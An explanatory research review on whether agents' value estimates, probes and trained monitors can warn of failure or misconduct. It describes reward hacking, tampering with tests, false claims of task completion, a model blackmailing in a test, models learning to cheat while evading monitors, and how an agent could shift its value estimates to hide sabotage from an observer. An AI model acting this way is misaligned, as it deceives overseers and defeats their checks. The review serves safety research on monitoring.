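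*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. Their reasons included simpler software, lower memory use and the critics' unreliable estimates. For agents that take many steps, researchers have extended GRPO's comparisons between attempts instead of bringing the critic back. *TRCA* (2026) describes one such method, GiGPO, which finds situations that recur across attempts and compares the steps the agent took in each.

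Critics have since regained some support, because long attempts are expensive to run and training with a critic gets more information from each one. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on command-line tasks. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, PPO, which uses a critic, scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO, which doesn't. With 2,048 attempts, they were within 0.6 points of each other. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also trains a critic for long tasks. Practice in 2026 is therefore mixed, and critics are most attractive for long tasks that are expensive to run, where an early warning would also be most useful.

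Even if developers keep the critic, it may not work outside training. Wei and colleagues let their critic see the hidden tests that would grade the task and the state the computer should end up in, neither of which the policy could see. This makes training more efficient, but that information isn't available for real tasks, so a monitor would need a critic that had learned to work without it.

*Unlocking the Critic* offers some evidence that a saved critic remains useful. Its method freezes a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics problems and uses its value estimate as the only reward for further training. The critic scored unfinished answers about as accurately as complete ones, which is what a monitor needs. However, when the raw estimate was the reward, the policy first did better than ordinary PPO and then lost the gain. The policy may have learned to exploit the critic's errors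 (see "How planning and training can make value estimates misleading").

### Looking for a value estimate inside the policy

If the critic is gone, the policy might still contain something like it, since an agent that chooses well might need to represent how well things are going. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, motivate their search with an equation for an idealised policy π:

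log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, V(s) is the value of the situation as a whole, and τ sets how random the choices are.

The equation connects the policy to value, but the policy depends only on the differences in value between actions. With τ = 0.1, a policy choosing between actions worth 0.9 and 0.8 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the same is true if the actions are worth 0.2 and 0.1. A policy can therefore choose well without representing whether its prospects are good or terrible. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given policy does represent this.

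In an early attempt, *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used PPO to train agents to play the video game Pong, then looked for value estimates in both the critic and the policy. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so a situation worth 0.6 to one player should be worth −0.6 to the other. The researchers could therefore train a probe without labelled values, by having it give the two players' views scores that add up to zero. An extra term in the training objective stopped it from scoring everything 0.

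The probe had some success at finding value in the critic's late layers, but in the policy it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both also reverse when the players swap places, so they satisfy the condition without being values. The researchers found value in the policy only when they trained a probe on the critic's outputs. They did not measure how accurate any of the probes were. The critic was also a poor standard, because it rated the players about even until the ball had passed the agent, too late for a warning to help.

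In the discussion of the project, one of the researchers posted a plan to train probes on the rewards that agents actually receive. A commenter felt this was "cheating", because it is hard to separate what happened from what the agent "thought" would happen. Probes for language models also learn from outcomes, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Neurons that track expected reward

Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the activations in one layer of a language model, whether the model would answer a question correctly. The network learned from temporal-difference errors, as a critic does. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights, and the predictions hardly got worse even when fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons remained. The researchers called the remaining neurons value neurons and found them in several models and on tests of mathematics, science,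 coding and instruction following.

The predictions were only modestly accurate. Before the model began its answer, the value neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two tests. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.52, and measuring the length of the question gave 0.62. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both tests. The researchers also used the number of neurons that gave the best result, which makes their method look slightly better than it is. By the end of the answer, the value neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

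Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model's reasoning depends on its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them in a layer to zero. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained for reasoning, normally solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. With these neurons set to zero, it solved between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on another mathematics test from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 percentage points.

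These neurons matter for reasoning, but that doesn't show that they encode a value estimate. If the model used them only to estimate its chances of success, removing them should not leave it almost unable to do mathematics. They may just be among the neurons with very large activations, on which many computations depend. Xu and colleagues name this as a possible confound and call their causal evidence preliminary. A more direct test would be to raise or lower the neurons' activity slightly and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to give up on an approach.

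The researchers also looked for neurons that track prediction error, which they named dopamine neurons. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer many times from the end of each paragraph. If 8 of 10 continuations starting just before a paragraph succeed, but only 3 of 10 starting just after it do, the prediction error for that paragraph, without discounting, is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. They trained a probe to predict these errors from the model's activations. In one example, a single neuron's activity dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

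This probe was useful for steering the model's reasoning. Three models solved 72.3% of problems on average when the probe chose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random and 67.3% when the model rated the candidates. The probe is largely untested as an alarm, because the researchers trained and evaluated it only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. The results don't show how often it would react to the many ordinary paragraphs with smaller effects.

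### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Other probes predict success from the whole hidden state rather than from particular neurons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that this gets harder when a model reasons at length. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.64 in predicting whether the majority of five answers would be right, and small nonlinear networks reached 0.76. On the related task of predicting the exact success rate, the nonlinear networks lost more accuracy than the linear probes, so some of the information may really become less accessible.

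For agents, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much stronger results. Its probes predict whether an attempt will fail, so that a program can stop the attempt early. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round with two small Qwen models. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe for the smaller model reached 0.59 after one round and 0.90 after three.

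A probe can score this well without measuring anything about the attempt in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one, using no information from the attempts themselves. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.50, which is chance, among attempts at the same task.

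The researchers then compared both measures on large collections of recorded attempts. These are the results for software agents based on Llama 3 models:

| Predictor | AUROC over all attempts | AUROC within the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task and model, ignoring the attempt | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Agent's behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Agent's behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

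Early in an attempt, hidden states did no better than behaviour. The researchers probed two newer models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted 500 software tasks ten times. Up to the tenth turn, the average AUROC within the same task was 0.513 for the first model and 0.509 for the second. The same hidden states revealed almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on. For Laguna-XS.2, the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

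The probes could still be good value estimates, because a hard task does have a lower value and a good critic would score it lower from the start. But the low score mostly reflects the task's difficulty, which an observer could have learned from past attempts. To decide whether to interrupt a particular attempt, the observer needs an estimate that changes when that attempt goes wrong, and in the early turns it barely does.

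The signal improves over the course of an attempt. When the researchers followed the same group of Llama attempts, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in measures of a model's uncertainty. Midway through a long task, those measures were poor predictors of eventual failure, and they separated failures from successes mainly near the end. An agent that is unsure halfway through may be about to try a better approach.

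Stronger agents may also be harder to read. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures tended to be less predictable in more capable models. The AUROC within a task was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This could explain part of the gap between their results and those in *Doomed from the Start*, whose models had at most 7 billion parameters. The other likely explanation is that the early probes in that paper were partly detecting which tasks were hard.

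In a simulation with the Laguna recordings, stopping bad attempts early saved computing time overall only once a monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. A less accurate monitor might still be worth having where an undetected failure could hurt someone.

An agent's hidden states can contain a lot of information about its next steps even when they contain little information about its success. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), the source of the recordings of these two models, reports that probes could predict properties of the program after future edits, up to 25 steps ahead. As with the Sokoban agents, the content of a plan may be easier to recover than its value.

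### Emotion concepts and described pain

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied a different kind of internal signal in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and found the pattern of activations that the stories for each emotion had in common. They then strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model worked on other tasks. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. It also increased reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening the pattern for calm reduced both.

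The commentary *how emotions affect llms*, from Stanford's Luo Lab, concludes that a kind of "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. Desperation is a natural signal to monitor because it resembles an inverted value estimate. On a coding task the model could not solve honestly, the desperation pattern grew stronger as attempts failed and weaker once a cheat had passed the tests. A critic's estimate of the chance of passing would fall and rise at about the same points.

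The desperation pattern resembles a critic only in part. It wasn't trained to forecast anything and has no units of reward, so an observer can't check it against outcomes as they could check a critic. It may also respond to a desperate character in a text the model is reading, even when the model's own task is going well. A model that cheats because cheating is easy and seems likely to work might show no desperation. But unlike a PPO critic after training, the pattern influences what the model does.

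Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for something closer to a good-or-bad score. They told Gemma-2-9B-it to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring "pain", and others that choosing 2 would bring "pleasure". The model almost always avoided 3 when the prompt attached pain to it.

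Probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first two layers. This is weak evidence of any evaluation, because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and the researchers tested the probes on their training prompts. Their intervention is more informative. They added the average difference between the pleasure and pain activations to later layers, which shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3. So this direction affects a choice between two digits in one short game, but the experiment doesn't show that it also tracks how well a long task is going.

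### Monitors trained on misconduct

All the signals of expected success can miss cheating, because cheating can be likely to succeed. Suppose a coding agent has a 30% chance of fixing a program honestly and a 95% chance of passing the tests by tampering with them. If passing the tests counts as success, an accurate value estimate for tampering is 0.95, which would reassure an observer who watched only for low scores.

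A monitor can instead learn from examples that people have labelled as misconduct. It then estimates whether the agent's behaviour looks like cheating, rather than how much reward will follow. Like the monitoring-only heads that Byrnes proposed, it depends on somebody choosing what to detect and finding the examples.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested such a monitor on agents that could cheat. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or a mixture. They trained the monitor to distinguish the activations of the version trained only on harmless examples from those of the version trained only on reward hacking. The agents then did household tasks in a text game with added actions, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete.

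| Share of reward hacking in the training examples | Average monitor score | Rate of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest average score rarely cheated, so a threshold of 0.93 on these averages would flag it and miss the version that cheated most. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score shows a tendency to cheat, which the agent acts on only when it has an opportunity. They therefore added context, such as the agent's previous action, the step it had reached and whether a cheating action was available. They also added entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token.

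The extra information clearly improved only one of the two kinds of prediction. For bad next actions in general, including invalid or pointless ones, the AUROC rose from 0.565 with the monitor's score alone to 0.667 with everything combined. For explicit exploits, it fell from 0.769 to 0.756. Adding only entropy lowered the AUROC for exploits to 0.744 but raised average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, from 0.134 to 0.156. The evidence is strong that one threshold is not enough, but mixed on whether context improves the detection of actual cheating.

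Exploits made up 184 of 7,322 steps, or 2.5%. Flagging the fifth of steps that the monitor scored as riskiest caught 68% of the exploits. About 125 of the 1,464 alerts, or 1 in 12, were real exploits. Training had also made some of these agents cheat, so exploits would probably be rarer with an ordinary agent, and a larger share of alerts would be false.

The main figures combine all five versions of the model, so the monitor could score well just by distinguishing between versions, a problem that also arises when easy and hard tasks are combined. It seems to do more than that, since it reached an AUROC of 0.834 within the one version trained on equal parts of both kinds of example, although this result comes from the most favourable setting and only 39 exploits. Subtracting the reward-hacking direction from the activations also reduced cheating in some of the mixed versions, so the direction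 has some influence on behaviour.

False claims of completion are another kind of misconduct with usable labels. An agent may fail to open a file, invent its contents and report that it has summarised it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, collected 3,210 attempts by three language models, 940 of which ended in a false claim of this sort. An attempt that ended with an honest report of failure counted as faithful. Their probe reads the model's activations at the first step, over the last few steps and at the final report. They compared it with a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, that read the full written record:

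| Agent's model | Probe: F1 | Probe: AUROC | Language model judge: F1 | Language model judge: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.791 | 0.923 | 0.765 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.801 | 0.909 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.786 | 0.934 | 0.696 | 0.838 |

The same probe can run during an attempt, using only the steps so far. Attempts in which the agent went on to make a false claim had higher average risk scores along the way than the others. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were high from the early steps. These averages show that some warning exists, but not how many false claims an alarm would catch at a given point.

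MCAIR also acts on the warning. When the risk score passes 0.5, the system instructs the agent to check whether its evidence supports what it is about to claim. With a prompt that pressed the agent not to give up, this cut false claims by Qwen3-8B from 80.9% of attempts to 19.7%. Asking for honesty in the prompt, without the probe, cut the rate to 33.1%, and combining the two cut it to 9.8%. Across the two models and three prompts tested, the average reduction was 40.6 percentage points. The warning did not need to identify the error, because the agent could review its own record. This only helps if the agent will correct itself when asked. Training an agent until it no longer triggers the probe would be riskier (see "How planning and training can make value estimates misleading").

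Part of the probe's accuracy may come from recognising impossible tasks. Every false claim came from a task that the researchers had made impossible, for example by withholding a file, while the successful attempts came from tasks that worked normally. The probe could not get a perfect score just by recognising impossible tasks, because honest reports of failure came from those tasks too. But for both Qwen models, the F1 score fell most when the researchers removed the activations from the first step, when the agent had read the task but not yet acted. Researchers could test how much of the signal concerns the false claim itself by comparing honest and false reports from repeated attempts at the same impossible task, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did for success and failure.

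## How planning and training can make value estimates misleading

Every critic and probe makes mistakes. Its errors may average out across plans picked at random, but a planner picks the plan with the highest score, which favours plans that the critic overrates. This selection causes overestimation even if the agent does not intend it.

### Why the chosen plan's score is too high

Suppose a planner compares 10 plans, each truly worth 10 points, and chooses the one the critic scores highest. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 10 errors is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen plan scores about 13. With 1,000 plans, the largest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the chosen plan scores about 16.5, though it is still worth only 10. Decision theorists call this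 overestimation the optimiser's curse.

Real plans differ in value, so a high score is usually partly deserved. If the true values are also normally distributed, with mean m and standard deviation a, and the errors have standard deviation b, the best guess at a plan's true value is

m + (score − m) × a² / (a² + b²)

With m = 10, a = 1 and b = 2, a plan that scores 16 is probably worth about 10 + 6 × 1/5 = 11.2. An observer could correct every score this way, but would need to know how large the critic's errors tend to be. The errors may be much larger than usual on plans unlike those in training, and the correction will then be too small.

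Rare but very large errors are worse. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is worthless but gets a score of 40, while good plans score about 10. Someone who checks 100 random plans has a 1% chance of finding such an error. TD-MPC2's planner scores 512 candidates in each of six rounds. If those were independent random plans, about 26% of its decisions would include at least one of these errors, and in those cases it would choose a worthless plan. Real candidates resemble one another, so the actual figure could be quite different, but a critic can pass a random check and still fail often when a planner searches for high scores.

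### Overestimation in trained agents

Learning can spread these errors from one situation to another. Q-learning, a common method, trains the critic's estimate for each action towards the reward plus the critic's highest estimate for any next action, discounted by γ. If all the next actions are truly worth 10 but the highest estimate is 13, then with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the earlier action's target is 11.7 instead of 9. The error then carries over to the estimates for the actions before that one.

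In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games from the screen, overestimated values to varying degrees in all 49 games they tested. The games were deterministic, so chance events did not cause the overestimation. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. In Pong, it played perfectly despite slight overestimation.

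Their remedy, Double DQN, has the current network pick the next action and an older copy of the network score it. If the current network overrates an action by chance, the copy may score it more accurately. The median result across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's, with random play counted as 0%. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the remedy is incomplete. The older copy is still a version of the same network and has many of the same errors.

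Actor-critic agents have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Training adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, so its effect gradually becomes similar to that of a planner picking the highest score. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this can produce overestimation, then measured it in two simulated walking and hopping tasks. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 situations with the rewards the policy actually collected over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were clearly too high. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the current critic and its older copy were nearly identical.

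Fujimoto and colleagues trained two critics and used the lower of their estimates as the training target for both. This can make the estimates too low, but they considered that much less harmful than estimates that are too high. A policy learns to favor overrated actions over underrated ones, so an estimate that is too low is less likely to spread.

### When the critic scores a different policy

Value estimates can also mislead in planning agents, because two parts of the agent can choose actions. In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the agent's actions, but the critic learns the value of the actions the policy network would choose. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the policy usually performs worse than the planner. Even a critic that predicted the policy's rewards perfectly could therefore underestimate the rewards the agent will get.

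The mismatch often makes the estimates too high. The planner chooses the actions in the agent's recorded experience, but the training target requires values for actions the policy would take, many of which are missing from the records. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's estimates with the rewards its policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple one-legged body that had to stand, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% for a humanoid body in two tasks.

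These errors can last because the planner keeps the agent away from the situations where they occur. An agent that always heads for the highest value estimate will visit an overrated situation, receive less reward than forecast and correct the estimate. A planner that looks a few steps ahead may find a better route and never go there. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of six situations. An agent that starts on the left always finds the best outcome and never tests its inflated estimate for another, but if it starts on the right, it relies on that estimate and ends up in a poor position. A monitor that tracked prediction errors only during runs from the left could miss the faulty estimate, because the agent never visits the situation it applies to.

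*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of planning by adding a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts from its policy. Value overestimation rose in nearly every task, and performance fell in 16 of 17. MR.Q's world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which usually benefited from planning, so an inaccurate world model was probably not the main cause.

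They largely solved the problem by using the lowest of 10 critics' estimates, both in training and when scoring plans. On five standard simulated bodies, MR.Q's average score was 1.46 without a planner and 0.67 with one, where 1 is the level of Fujimoto's 2018 agent. With the planner, the 10 critics and some smaller changes, it was 1.54. Reducing the number of critics to two lowered the score by 0.63 points. Lin and colleagues had proposed keeping the policy close to the planner's recorded actions, but Chang's agent scored higher than theirs on all four sets of tasks.

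An observer can't assume that every estimate is too high, though. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports tests in which TD-MPC2's estimates were too low. When the researchers trained it without a planner, it gave almost the same low estimate for every episode, apparently because it had never experienced anything better.

Low scores can also come from the search. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of situations in which one of 10 actions leads onwards at each step and the other nine lead to a dead end. Even with a perfect world model and critic, a planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has only about a 63% chance of finding the right one. With sequences of 10 actions, the chance is about 1 in 10 million. If the planner misses the right sequence, every plan it finds correctly scores zero, even though an excellent plan exists.

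### What the remedies do to the reading

Each remedy changes what the observed number means. Borrowing an idea from double Q-learning, an observer can check for overestimation by scoring the chosen plan with a critic that played no part in choosing it. In the example with 1,000 plans, the planner's critic gives the chosen plan about 16.5, while a second critic with independent errors would give it 10 on average, and the gap shows the overestimation. But Fujimoto and colleagues warn that their two critics were not fully independent, and the gap disappears if both overrate the same plan.

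Using the lowest of several estimates as a plan's score is deliberately pessimistic. For any one plan, the lowest of 10 independent, normally distributed estimates is about 1.5 standard deviations too low. Choosing the plan with the highest score introduces an upward bias, which grows with the number of plans compared. With 1,000 plans, the two biases nearly cancel, and the chosen plan's score is less than a tenth of a standard deviation too high. With only 10 plans, it is about 0.7 standard deviations too low. The same score can therefore mean different things depending on how many plans the planner compared.

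A low minimum also has more than one explanation. If five critics score one plan at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and all score another at 2, both plans have a minimum of 2. The planner may be right to avoid both, but the critics disagree only about the first. An observer who receives only the minimum can't tell the two cases apart, so a monitor should record each critic's estimate.

Other agents subtract a penalty for disagreement. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, calculate the value at the end of an imagined plan as

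adjusted value = Q − η(u) × u

where Q is the ordinary estimate, u is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and η(u) is a weight that rises when the disagreement is large compared with recent cases. Suppose the maximum weight is 1, Q is 10 and u is 2. If disagreement has recently averaged 2, the weight is 0.5 and the adjusted value is 9. If it has averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight is about 0.88 and the adjusted value is about 8.2. The plan and the critics' opinions of it are identical in both cases.

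This method, combined with two other changes, raised the average result on a difficult balancing task from 98 to 387, although results varied widely between runs and the benefits depended on the task. Boyalakuntla and colleagues caution that disagreement is only a proxy for uncertainty and does not measure the critic's actual error. Because the adjusted value combines the forecast with doubt about the forecast, an alarm on low values would respond to either a low forecast or high doubt.

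### Searching for plans that fool the critic

Byrnes describes the relation between planning and scoring as adversarial. The part of the agent that generates thoughts searches for ones that score highly, so it is in effect also searching for ways to distort the assessors that produce the scores. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want a distorted score. Byrnes compares it to crying. People can't usually cry at will, but they may manage it by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. An agent without direct control over an assessor might similarly find thoughts that produce the desired reading. A more capable agent might rewrite the assessor's settings, so Byrnes recommends making assessors as hard to manipulate as possible.

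Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should avoid building agents whose goal is a high score from an evaluator. Turner's example is a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, while another cares about choosing plans that his model of his mother would rate highly. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he discovers flaws in her judgement. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve time near the teacher get slightly higher ratings. Eventually he finds a meaningless scribble that his model of her would rate at 10 million.

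The second child would keep working hard only if his mother's ratings were sound for every plan he could think of. Turner considers this hopeless for a highly capable agent, even if the goal is as simple as making diamonds. He thinks a smarter evaluator wouldn't help much, because the agent can design plans that exploit its remaining weaknesses. For the same reason, Turner objects to searching over all possible plans, which must include those best suited to fooling the evaluator.

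Turner's argument applies to agents that try to get the highest possible rating from their evaluator, which not every agent that evaluates plans does. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but isn't trying to maximize its rating. TD-MPC2 is closer to the agents Turner describes because its planner does nothing except search for high scores, though it searches only short sequences of actions and takes some of its candidates from a trained policy.

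Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. Such an agent would avoid lines of thought that were likely to fool it, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds. Participants in the discussion of Turner's essays replied similarly to the worry that an agent would corrupt its own critic. Suppose an agent that wants a million dollars considers altering its mind so that it believes it has them. Its present critic gives the plan a low score because the agent has no money in the predicted outcome. The altered critic would rate that outcome highly, but it doesn't exist yet, so it can't influence the decision.

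This reply is convincing about self-deception, provided that the world model predicts the deception. It doesn't help if the critic has the wrong values. A critic that has learned to score counterfeit money as highly as real money will approve a plan to print it, even if the agent doesn't deceive itself. The reply also fails for an agent that has come to value its own reward signal. Byrnes thinks this could happen if the agent has a concept of that signal and learns to associate it with good results. The agent might then tamper with the signal and try to stop people from undoing the change.

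Others doubted that an agent would often propose such plans, because its plan generator learned from plans that had worked. One participant compared this to producing 10,000 pictures with a trained face generator and keeping the five that a face detector scores highest. The participant bet that all five would still be faces, whereas an unrestricted search would find meaningless patterns that the detector accepts. Staying close to familiar plans should limit the errors but doesn't remove them. The planner that Chang and colleagues added to MR.Q also took some of its candidates from a trained policy, and overestimation still rose.

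Turner's critics replied that designers who try to make an agent value diamonds may accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, or for any clear stone. Byrnes objected similarly that what the programmers call exploiting an error may look to the agent like a brilliant way to make diamonds. Turner answered that an agent's values can be imperfect without causing disaster, whereas an evaluator that scores plans from an unlimited search must be right about everything. Which design is safer remains in dispute. Badly trained values and exploited evaluator errors look the same to someone watching the scores, because in both cases the critic gives a high value to a plan that people would reject.

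### Penalising the alarm

Training can apply the same pressure more slowly. Suppose developers reduce the reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the bad behaviour or by continuing it without setting off the alarm, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks where cheating could raise its score. It could overwrite the tests in programming problems, agree with a patient's wrong guess in medical questions, or invent facts in biographies. They found that models can learn to keep cheating while setting off fewer alarms, including alarms from monitors not used in training.

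A penalty can work if it makes cheating earn less on average than an honest attempt. On the programming problems, code that passed the tests earned 3.5 points in total. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. With these figures, cheating would earn more if the detection rate fell below 75%. The calculation therefore depends on the monitor staying accurate as the model changes.

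A monitor's accuracy before training turned out to be a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that received the correct answers but made random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Unlike random mistakes, a critic's errors usually have a pattern that a model can learn. For instance, KataGo's critic misjudged a particular shape.

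Wong and colleagues got better results by making the monitors more sensitive and replacing some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger language model as judge or, when the monitor was a probe, left flagged attempts out of training instead of penalising them. On the medical questions, these changes reduced wrongful agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. On the biographies, the improved judge reduced cheating by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Easier problems helped even without a monitor. Cheating took hold in every run on the hardest programming problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so they may not apply to larger models or unknown loopholes.

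These monitors read text or internal activations rather than value estimates, but the same reasoning should apply to any signal that developers put into the reward, including a safety critic's score or the output of Byrnes's assessors. A possible example is the policy in *Unlocking the Critic*, which improved and then got worse when its only reward was a frozen critic's estimate.

Developers can create the same pressure without a penalty. If they train 20 versions of an agent and release the one that raises the fewest alarms, they favour agents that behave well, but also agents whose dangerous plans the monitor misses. A monitor kept out of both training and selection provides a more independent check, though it can also lose accuracy.

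### Error, training pressure and deliberate deception

The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Accidental errors are common, and researchers have measured them in agents that play Atari and board games or control simulated bodies. Training pressure on monitors is well established in language models, but Wong's experiments did not test it on a critic's value estimates.

To manipulate its value estimates deliberately, an agent would also have to represent the fact that people read them, and change them to mislead those people. None of these experiments shows an agent doing that. Wong's models did overwrite the tests that graded them, but training rewarded them for it, which explains the behaviour without any plan to deceive an observer. Byrnes and Turner give reasons to expect manipulation from much more capable agents, but their arguments are still predictions.

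### What a false score would cost the agent

If an agent uses its value estimates to make decisions, falsifying them can also change what it decides. Suppose it values a plan for sabotage at 10 and an honest plan at 6, and any value above 8 sets off an alarm. If it lowers the value of sabotage to 5 to avoid the alarm, its planner will prefer the honest plan, and the false estimate will have prevented the sabotage it was supposed to hide. If the agent carries out the sabotage anyway, some other part of it must be comparing the plans, and the observer has been monitoring estimates that don't determine what the agent does.

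Temporal-difference training also makes a false estimate harder for the agent to maintain. It pulls each estimate towards the rewards that follow, so the agent would have to keep interfering with its own training. This gives observers a good reason to prefer scores that the agent needs for its own decisions.

The protection covers only changes that alter the agent's choice. If the agent subtracts 4 from every value, sabotage falls from 10 to 6 and the honest plan from 6 to 2, so the alarm doesn't go off and the planner still chooses sabotage. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise note that accidental errors leave the agent's preferences unchanged if they make every estimate too high by the same amount. A monitor could catch such a shift by comparing forecasts with results. If γ = 0.9 and the estimates were otherwise accurate, subtracting 4 from all of them would produce a prediction error of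 +0.4 at every step until the episode ended.

Changing the scale of the value estimates is more likely to affect which plan the agent chooses. Suppose one plan earns 4 points immediately and another leads to a situation worth 6. If the agent halves its value estimates but not its predicted rewards, the second plan falls to 3 and the planner switches to the first. The agent avoids such losses only if the change preserves the order of the plans.

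Component values can mislead an observer without affecting the agent's choice, because the planner uses only their sum. The server assistant's flattering report has a task value of 1 and an approval value of 7. If the agent swapped them, the total would still be 8 and the agent would make the same choice, but an observer would think it was writing the report for the good of the servers. The prediction errors for the separate components would eventually reveal the swap, but perhaps only after the manager had read the report.

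A false estimate also does the agent no harm at the moment of action if its decision doesn't depend on the estimate. This happens when the agent acts from habit without consulting its critic, or when the estimate comes from a head used only for monitoring. Designers could let such a head veto plans, so that a false estimate would affect what the agent does. But the planner would then search for plans that the head accepts, and the head's mistakes would again help decide which plans get through.
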